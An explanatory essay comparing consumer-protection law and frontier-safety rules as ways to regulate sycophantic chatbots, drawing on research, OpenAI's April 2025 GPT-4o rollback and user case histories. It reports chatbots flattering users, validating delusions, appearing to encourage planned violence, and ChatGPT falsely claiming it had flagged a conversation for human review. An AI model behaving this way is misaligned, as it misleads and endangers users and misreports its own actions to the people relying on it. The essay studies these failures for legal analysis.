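# Regulating Sycophantic Chatbots: Consumer-Protection and Dark-Pattern Law Compared with Frontier-Safety Rules

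## What chatbot sycophancy is, and two ways the law can classify it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Researchers were measuring it in commercial assistants by 2023. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and the new version flattered people so freely that the company withdrew it within days. Lawsuits, statutes and official warnings have followed, drawing on two different bodies of law. Consumer law treats a flattering chatbot as a product that may hurt its users. Frontier-safety rules, which are newer and apply to developers of the most capable AI models, concern harm on a very large scale. They cover sycophancy, if at all, as a sign that a model has learned something its developers did not intend.

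### Flattery, honest agreement and plain error

Two invented exchanges show the range of chatbot sycophancy. In the first, a user asks which planet has the most known moons, and the chatbot correctly answers Saturn. When the user replies that it is surely Jupiter, the chatbot apologises and agrees. In the second, a user says she will resign tomorrow and put her savings into a café, though she has no lease and has not worked out the costs. When she asks for an opinion, the chatbot praises her courage and tells her to trust her instincts.

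The first reply is false, as anyone can check. The second contains no false statement but is flawed because of what it leaves out. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy in a way that covers both, as behaviour that puts affirming the user's beliefs, preferences or self-image ahead of independent judgement or needed correction, whether or not the reply contains an error. Politeness, warmth and empathy do not count by themselves. The chatbot could have been just as kind to the would-be café owner while telling her to do the sums first.

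Honest agreement is not sycophancy, so sycophancy is hard to measure without deciding whether the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built an automated grader that first labels the user's claim (as valid, invalid or contested, for example) and then classifies the reply. It flags a reply only for failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 275 of 299 examples.

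Hallucination, where a model states a falsehood by mistake, can look identical to sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates the two by first asking the question neutrally and counting only cases where the model has shown it can answer correctly. The moon exchange passes that test because the chatbot had already answered Saturn. The café exchange has no correct answer to check against, and distinguishing tact from sycophancy in personal advice remains a matter of judgement.

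People usually flatter out of self-interest, but *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) traces chatbot flattery to design choices and optimisation goals that favour agreement, with no calculated self-interest on the chatbot's part. A court looking for a motive would therefore have to look at the company.

### How training rewards agreement

Developers build a chatbot by training a model to predict text (pretraining), then fine-tuning it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They usually then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage that most researchers have blamed for sycophancy. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer, and then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If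 the people choosing tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores agreement highly, and adjusting the chatbot to those scores amplifies that preference.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains the mechanism. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time before this training, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. At β = 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, which raises the rate to 54%. At β = 2, the rate reaches 76%. If both kinds of answer score the same, it stays at 30%.

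Much therefore depends on whether people actually prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped. The paper also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for its Claude 2 chatbot. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, though it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had selected these sycophantic answers for persuasiveness, so everyday sycophantic replies would probably win less often.

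More recent work makes RLHF look less like the sole culprit:

- Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by margins of only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points across three datasets, and often most clearly where the user was right.
- Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each training stage. Before preference training began, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.
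- Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two behaviours with different origins. Deferring to a claim in the prompt was present in every model straight after pretraining. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects, as in the moon exchange, mostly appeared later.

The two stage-by-stage studies tested models with three to eight billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on ChatGPT because it requires a copy of the model from every training stage. Still, where sycophancy originates matters for blame. Yang and colleagues point out that the RLHF explanation tends to attribute the problem to users' preferences. If much of it comes from the data a developer chose for earlier stages, the developer has a weaker defence in saying that users wanted it.

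Developers also have commercial reasons to tolerate some flattery. Chatbot companies depend on subscriptions and habitual use, and people come back to a product that makes them feel good. The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, described a "Code Orange" at OpenAI in October 2025, when the company's newest model was not connecting with users emotionally and management wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who felt its successor lacked the older model's warmth. By then only customers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima.

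The incentive has limits. The same article reports that OpenAI dropped GPT-4o partly because it had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. It is also unclear how much revenue flattery brings in. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for AI companies by former US consumer-protection officials, asks whether any of them has run experiments comparing how sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions affect retention and paid conversions.

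### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had tried to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which produced answers that were supportive but disingenuous. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains much more. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the formula above, the scores of agreeable answers had probably risen relative to those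 of corrections. Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the user trial, which it later called the wrong decision. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had no pre-release test for it and had not asked its testers to look for it. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds that staff had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem before the release.

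The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before any conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user metrics looked good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

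According to the second account, OpenAI already had checks that could block a release, but they didn't cover sycophancy. They mostly concerned malicious users and, for the most advanced models, severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company had in effect classified sycophancy as a matter of tone, which is directly relevant to the law.

### Product defect or misalignment

A lawyer who treats sycophancy as a product defect asks who was harmed, whether the design caused the harm, and whether the company warned people or misled them. The developer's intent is secondary, so a companion app built to express adoration for its users could be defective even if it works exactly as planned.

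Misalignment is a different kind of fault, in which the model acts to win approval rather than as its developers intended. The evidence for it is a gap between specification and behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of intended model behaviour, prohibits sycophancy, but GPT-4o was sycophantic in April 2025. A model can be misaligned without injuring anyone. The wrong answer about Jupiter is harmless to almost everyone, yet it shows that pressure from a user can displace a correct answer the model would otherwise give. Safety researchers worry about the consequences as models take on work that people cannot easily check. Sharma and colleagues found that raters without access to reference material identified the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so approval becomes a less reliable guide to the truth when people depend on it most.

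The classification affects who can act against sycophancy and when. If it is a product defect, existing consumer and product-liability law applies. Regulators, state attorneys general and injured users can all bring cases, generally once the product is on the market and there is evidence of an injury or a misleading claim. Classifying it as misalignment points towards frontier-safety rules, which public authorities enforce and which can require a developer to assess a model before releasing it. But those rules cover only the most capable models and very large-scale harms, and bad advice to a café owner falls far short of that scale.

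In practice, officials mix the two. In December 2025 a coalition of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They described a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", a definition from the alignment literature. The laws they invoked first were mostly consumer and product laws: duties to warn, bans on defective products and on unfair or deceptive practices, and protections for children's privacy online. They added that some chatbot conversations may break state criminal law, for example by encouraging a user to commit a crime, and that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal.

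Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. This treats the flattery as serving the company's purposes, which is close to the opposite of misalignment. OpenAI says the flattery was an accident of training, which fits the misalignment label better. That explanation may not help the company under consumer law, though, because a product can be defective even if the defect was accidental.

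### Testing, disclosure and liability

Under either classification, how much a law can do about sycophancy depends on its rules for testing, disclosure and liability. The first question is whether it can require a developer to test for sycophancy before release and hold back a model that does badly. The second is what the developer must tell users, regulators or the public about test results, known tendencies and incidents. The third is who can make the developer pay or change its product, and what they have to prove.

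In their letter, the attorneys general touch on all three. They ask for safety tests before release, publication of the results, direct notice to users who were exposed to harmful outputs, and recall procedures for products that a company cannot fix. They also warn that companies may already be breaking the law. They asked the companies to confirm their commitment by 16 January 2026, but the letter creates no new duties, so any enforcement depends on existing statutes.

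These powers also differ in when they take effect. A duty that applies before release can prevent harm, but someone must decide in advance what to measure and how much sycophancy is too much. Graders like the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues built suggest that sycophancy can be measured, at least in single replies, but the threshold is a policy choice. The law must also specify which releases trigger the duty. A rule that applied only to new model launches would have missed OpenAI's April update, which the company regarded as fairly subtle and did not announce in advance.

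Penalties after harm don't require an agreed threshold, but they require someone who was injured or at least misled. They often also require proof that the chatbot's replies caused the injury, which is hard to show when the user was already unwell. They also come late, as OpenAI pulled the update within days but the eight state suits came almost eighteen months afterwards. How much penalties affect the next release depends on whether developers expect to be caught and how much they expect to pay.

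## How common flattery is, and what harm has been shown

A court or regulator may have to decide whether users were harmed and what caused the harm, as well as whether users could reasonably have avoided it or whether flattery changed their choices. Researchers have measured how often chatbots flatter far better than how the flattery affects people. The evidence about users consists of experiments, which mostly find modest average changes in hundreds of volunteers, and case histories of a few people who came to serious harm.

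### How often chatbots flatter

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy as one of six "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The other five are favouring the developer's own products, feigning friendship to retain the user, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text the user only wanted rephrased or summarised). The study tested 14 models on 660 prompts, and three language models graded the replies. A reply counted as sycophantic if it showed even slight dishonesty that reinforced the user's existing beliefs, such as encouraging climate scepticism in someone who mentioned reading sceptical articles.

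Sycophancy was the rarest of the six patterns, at 13% of replies, against 79% for sneaking. Claude 3 Opus scored 1%, GPT-4o 16% and Mistral 7B 32%. These scores are out of date, since every model tested dates from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so 13% is a poor guide to ordinary use. A test for dishonesty would probably pass the chatbot that encouraged the would-be café owner, because its reply contained nothing false. The differences between models are more useful to a regulator. Models from the same developer had similar overall rates of dark patterns, which Kran and colleagues read as a possible sign of company policy. This is some evidence that developers have some control over the behaviour, but it is not evidence of injury, because no users took part in the study.

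Later work has concentrated on social sycophancy, the excessive validation of a person's conduct or self-image. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post selected, the top comment blamed the writer. The models' replies said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time on average. In one example reported by Fortune (2026), a user had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park. ChatGPT's reply blamed the park for having no bins and called the user "commendable" for looking for one.

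When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed their actions 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers based that figure only on replies that plainly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, about 885 of 3,027 for the typical model. They report that the pattern held when they counted the rest.

The most recent measurements come from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, published in November. They put quarrels from the same forum to four chatbots, both through the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and researchers use. For 1,000 posts, a language model graded whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing of events. The fourth measure used another 1,000 quarrels, each told once from either side, and counted the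 cases where the chatbot told both parties they were not at fault. Taking the four measures together, the shares of sycophantic results were:

| Chatbot | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

The gap between the app and API figures may matter more to a regulator than the figures themselves. Consumers use the apps, but Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies in which 96% relied mainly on APIs. A company that tested only its API could honestly report a figure well below what its customers experience. Companies often give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, which might explain the gap, but the study could not isolate the effect of any one feature.

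The gap sometimes runs the other way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) scored open praise in 20-turn conversations on an intensity scale that went up to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored just under 0.8 on both. A regulator who tested only for praise might see that drop in scores and think the problem mostly solved, and would miss the less obvious forms in the table.

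A defendant could dispute the measured levels of sycophancy. Klem and Peters accept that validation and softened criticism are sometimes just good manners, and that a Reddit forum is no moral authority. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) points out that researchers derived the categories of social sycophancy from theory, without checking whether people perceive them as distinct. Rankings also depend on the test. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of explicit agreement and the least sycophantic on the main benchmark of social sycophancy. The results from two-sided quarrels are harder to dispute, because a chatbot that clears both parties has judged the same conflict inconsistently. On that measure, ChatGPT was 24 percentage points worse in the app than through the API, while DeepSeek was much better in the app (43%) than through the API (82%).

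All these tests use prompts that researchers selected. The Washington Post instead analysed 47,000 real ChatGPT conversations obtained through the Internet Archive. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, the newspaper found about 17,500 replies that began by affirming the user's beliefs with a word like "yes" or "correct", roughly ten for every "no". The count doesn't measure how many of those replies were sycophantic, because "yes" is often the right answer. The archived conversations also aren't a random sample of what people ask.

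Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a review of 47,000 chats, apparently the same one, for examples of wildly false claims that support its allegation that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's reliability. The review is probably more useful in court for this than as evidence of how common flattery is, because prevalence figures can show that a product regularly flatters users but not how the flattery affects them.

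### Experiments on users

Cheng and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on the effects of flattery. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post, then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or blamed them. In the second, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a modified GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

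On seven-point scales, people who got the flattering version rated themselves more in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one in the second. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Because participants were randomly assigned their replies, the experiments are good evidence that the replies changed what people intended to do. But the live experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to disapprove, and no group talked to a neutral one, so some of the difference may come from people becoming more stubborn or more conciliatory when a chatbot criticises them. The researchers measured intentions immediately after one conversation, about quarrels they had deliberately kept low-stakes. A weaker wish to apologise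 is also quite different from the financial or physical harm that consumer cases usually involve.

Users may have trouble protecting themselves, because many participants apparently did not notice the chatbot's slant. They described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI did not detectably change the size of the effect, which weakens the argument that only unusually fragile users are at risk.

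*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included the neutral baseline and reported less alarming results. It compared an unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with a version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and with two flattering versions, one mild and one extreme. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had drafted. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed modest effects, and participants did not ask about their marriage or health. A company accused of harming ordinary users would still want to cite these results.

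The same paper would also help an injured user who has to show that a safer design was feasible. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions, the unmodified model's accuracy was 59.6% and that of the accuracy-first version was 81.9%. The two differed only in their written instructions, so the safer design would cost very little to adopt.

Emotional dependence presumably takes longer to develop than these experiments lasted. Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the study lonelier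 and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less.

That last result is a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They did not vary how flattering the chatbot was, and every participant used one, so the study cannot show the effects of flattery or of chatbot use in general.

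Random assignment supports narrower conclusions, about voice and topic. With daily time held constant, voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the voice modes also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for time when the assignment itself changed it can distort the comparison. Fang and colleagues therefore prove neither injury nor causation for a claim about sycophancy. Their paper may be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew, because the company's own researchers helped report a link between heavy use and dependence in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update.

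### Why users' preference for flattery cuts both ways

A company can cite these experiments to argue that people who rate a product highly and want to use it again are satisfied customers. US unfair-practice law weighs benefits against harm, and pleasant conversation is a benefit. Naveed and Fain's results strengthen this argument. Their participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the unmodified one. Those who discussed policy with it were also more likely than users of the unmodified model to end up less confident in their opinions. Making a chatbot less sycophantic can evidently have drawbacks for users, at least when a developer does it with blunt instructions.

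A regulator can use this preference for flattery to explain why the market won't correct the problem. Customers normally abandon a product that serves them badly, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the people whose judgement had shifted trusted the chatbot more and were keener to return. They probably weren't choosing flattery knowingly either, since many thought they were hearing an objective view. But when people were asked in the abstract what they expect of AI, they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, according to an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain.

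The argument that flattery benefits users looks weakest when a developer adds the flattery on purpose. Neither of Naveed and Fain's flattering versions scored significantly higher than the unmodified model on respect, trust or satisfaction. If that holds more widely, users gain little they value when flattery is raised above its usual level, but lose something when it is reduced. The preference Cheng and colleagues measured may partly be a dislike of chatbots that find fault.

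### Allan Brooks and other case histories

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who ran a small business, had no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and more than a million words of conversation in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He came to believe that the discovery could bring down the internet and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that he eventually broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He was left shaken and afraid that he had an undiagnosed disorder.

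After Brooks realised that ChatGPT was reinforcing his delusions, it told him it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the harm and quoting the chats. He received mostly generic replies, some about personalisation settings.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the logs with automated classifiers. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. Zeff (2025) notes in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that the agreement figure comes from a sample of 200 messages from a much longer exchange. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation but had not connected them to the rest of its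 safety work. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

The Brooks logs are unusually good evidence for a court. They record exactly what the chatbot wrote, and Brooks's lack of psychiatric history removes one obvious alternative explanation. His messages to support show that OpenAI had notice of the problem. The dates also help him, because OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update before the end of April, and restoring the older model evidently had not stopped the behaviour. But the percentages measure how much the chatbot agreed with Brooks, and nobody can rerun those weeks with a franker chatbot to see whether he would have stayed well. ChatGPT's false claims about reporting the conversation raise fewer difficulties, because they concern the product itself and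 anyone can check them.

Alex Taylor, by contrast, already had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. In April 2025, at 35, he came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. When he told the chatbot that he planned violence, its first replies appeared to encourage him, before its safety filters took over and it urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. OpenAI could argue that his illness alone explains the delusion, and a family suing in such a case would have to show that the replies made it worse.

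Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, totalling 391,562 messages. They describe a pattern in which a user brings a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it, sometimes helping to build on it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists ruined relationships, ruined careers and one participant's suicide among the outcomes. Because the sample includes only people who reported harm, it can't show how often similar conversations end without harm.

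### From average effects to individual injury

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, because some people in any population that large will have such symptoms and the estimate has no comparison group.

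This low rate makes the experiments and the case histories hard to connect. If flattery doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, it would be a disaster at ChatGPT's scale, but an experiment would need around 34,000 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The flattering and disapproving groups in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues had about 400 people each, so we would expect less than one case in either group.

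The absence of a significant effect in Naveed and Fain's studies is not evidence that severe harm never happens. Nor does a one-point average shift in how right people feel about a quarrel establish that flattery drove Brooks, or anyone else, into a delusion. This gap between average effects and individual harm matters less to a regulator, who can often rely on effects across many users, than to an injured person, who must prove what happened to her. She will need her own logs and medical history, and probably an expert willing to link the two.

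Only chatbot companies have enough users to measure rare harms directly. Georgetown Law's list of questions includes whether companies have compared short sessions with long ones that draw on the chatbot's memory, and how many complaints about sycophancy they have received. OpenAI's logs from April 2025 could be especially informative because investigators could compare signs of distress before, during and after the sycophantic update. Adler, whom Santa Clara University quotes, has warned that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Outsiders who want to study the April logs will probably need the legal power to demand them.

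## How unfair-practice law applies to a flattering chatbot

A US regulator would start with section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state statutes. The FTC explained in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that Congress kept the wording general because any list of forbidden practices would soon have gone out of date. These statutes therefore apply to chatbots without new legislation. "No law has an AI exemption," the US privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

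### The tests for unfairness and deception

A practice can be unfair, deceptive, or both, as Federal Reserve guidance on the same rules for banks explains.

Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, as quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), gives the FTC "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless it meets three conditions. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

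The 1980 statement explains how the FTC reads each condition. Substantial injury usually means lost money, though unwarranted health and safety risks can also count. A small harm to many people may be enough, and so may a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC normally trusts consumers to look after themselves, and steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to their free choice. When it weighs benefits against harm, it also counts the burden a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate.

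The FTC (1983) set out the deception test in a second policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. The FTC does not have to show that the practice actually deceived anyone or, as Fair (2019) notes, injured anyone.

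Some state courts use an older and looser definition of unfairness. Florida's courts have used both that definition and the federal one. In a 2003 case, the state's supreme court asked whether a practice goes against settled public policy and is also unethical, unscrupulous, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. In 2014, a Florida appeals court applied the federal three-part test. The FTC once listed unethical conduct among its own criteria, but said in 1980 that it had never relied on that alone and never would.

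North Carolina's courts also judge practices by a list of adjectives, such as "unscrupulous." Sawchak (2012) complains that judges usually can't explain why a practice does or doesn't fit the list, which makes cases unpredictable. He wants them to add the federal requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. That requirement is hard to meet in a flattery case, so the choice of test could decide the outcome. Under the list alone, a state might be able to call the exploitation of lonely users unscrupulous without first proving that they couldn't have protected themselves.

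### A business plan and a $30,000 loss

Suppose the would-be café owner shows her business plan to a general-purpose chatbot that costs her $20 a month. The plan assumes 200 customers a day on a quiet street and leaves out wages. The chatbot replies that the plan is exceptionally strong, that the numbers look solid and that she should trust her instincts. The provider warns in small print below the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes. She signs a lease, but the café closes after eight months and she loses $30,000.

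The loss is substantial, but it is harder to show that the chatbot caused it. She had already decided to resign, and cafés fail for many reasons. The FTC could avoid arguing about her café, because the statute also covers practices that are likely to cause injury. The agency would then need to show that the model regularly approves plans with obvious gaps and that people spend money because it approved them. Testers could establish the first point in an afternoon, but the second would need new research. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues were about quarrels, and Naveed and Fain found no significant effect on opinions or on the quality of users' emails.

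**Emotional harm.** Suppose she never opens the café, but months of praise leave her dependent on the chatbot and estranged from a husband who doubted the plan. According to the 1980 statement, emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A footnote leaves room for extreme cases in which someone can clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and compares them to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. Loneliness and dependence would probably fail this test unless they led to more concrete harm. Most of the effects measured in experiments, such as feeling more in the right after a quarrel, would fail too. The worst case histories, involving self-harm or a psychotic episode, would probably qualify because a regulator could present them as health risks.

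**Could she have avoided the loss?** The company would argue that she easily could have. An accountant would have spotted the missing wages for perhaps a couple of hundred dollars, and a second chatbot might have done it for free. The FTC accepts that although people could in theory avoid almost any injury, for example by hiring experts to test everything they buy, this is often too expensive to expect of them. That doesn't help her much, because an hour with an accountant costs little compared with the $30,000 at stake.

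A regulator would do better to argue that she had no reason to seek a second opinion, because she thought the chatbot had just given her an honest one. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called a flattering chatbot objective about as often as a disapproving one. The small print doesn't solve this problem, because it warns her only about occasional mistakes and she needed to know that the chatbot tends to agree with its users.

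The FTC's home insulation rule is probably the best precedent in unfair-practice law for requiring companies to test chatbots for flattery and publish the results. The FTC's 1980 statement lists withholding critical performance data, or failing to generate it, among the practices that hinder free choice. Insulation buyers once had no standard measure for comparing products, so they could not reasonably avoid choosing badly. The rule set a testing method and made sellers disclose the result in their advertising. People choosing a chatbot are in much the same position, with no standard sycophancy score to compare. However, the FTC needed a formal rule to impose these requirements, and insulating power is much easier to define than sycophancy.

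The FTC also recognises undue influence over "highly susceptible" people, such as cancer patients who buy fraudulent cures. It applies this ground only to "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. In one older case, a dance studio's sales teams would not let a customer leave the room until she signed a contract. Unprompted praise for a business plan is much less coercive. The argument is stronger for a teenager or someone experiencing a delusion, whose ability to seek another view is already impaired. For an ordinary adult like the café owner, the case could easily fail on avoidability.

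Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends largely on how the regulator defines the practice. If the practice is offering a chatbot, the benefits are enormous and exceed the losses from a few failed cafés. If it is releasing a model that praises plans it should question, only the benefits of that praise count. The 1980 statement supports the narrower comparison, since it refers to benefits "that the practice produces".

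Naveed and Fain's results suggest that those benefits are real but limited, so a regulator has a better case against flattery that a developer added, or found and left in place, than against ordinary warmth. The remedy's drawbacks matter too, including whatever users lose if a franker chatbot is also more curt.

**Whether praise is a representation.** Deception law deals mostly with what companies claim about their products. The FTC generally doesn't pursue opinions that consumers recognize as opinions, or puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. A chatbot's advice to "trust your instincts," for example, is neither true nor false. But an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, if it misrepresents what it is based on, or if a listener reasonably takes it as an implied statement of fact.

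The first of these exceptions is hard to apply, because it is unclear whether a chatbot holds opinions at all. The others fit better. "The numbers look solid" implies that something has checked the numbers, and a reasonable person who had just pasted them in would probably believe it. Sellers also can't always excuse a claim as mere exaggeration. The FTC once rejected the defense that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was harmless puffery, because the phrase made the seller's other inflated claims more believable.

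Materiality is not straightforward here, because the law is concerned with consumers' decisions about a product, and the praise influenced what she did about a café, which the chatbot company doesn't sell. A regulator could reply that relying on a chatbot's advice is itself conduct regarding the chatbot, which seems a fair reading of the FTC's wording. It could also argue that praise kept her subscribing, but then the case would mainly concern the $20 a month rather than the $30,000.

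A case based on what the company left out avoids much of this difficulty. In the FTC's view, anyone who sells a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. Its examples of deception include selling "systematically defective products or services without adequate disclosures". Suppose the company invites people to use its chatbot for business advice, knows from its own tests that the model tends to approve weak plans, and doesn't tell them. The deception is then the failure to disclose, so nobody has to decide whether a compliment is a statement of fact. The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that buyers needed the information. A routine disclaimer may not be enough to fix the omission.

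This approach gives developers a reason not to measure sycophancy, since they would then have no damaging results to conceal. The words "should have known" reduce that incentive, especially now that OpenAI's withdrawn update has made the problem well publicized. Failing to generate important performance data can also count against a company under the unfairness test.

The FTC might also hesitate because chatbots are cheap and people use them constantly. It closely examines deception cases before bringing them over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate, because sellers who want repeat business have little reason to lie. That reasoning is weak for chatbots, because users can't easily evaluate the advice and flattery itself may bring them back.

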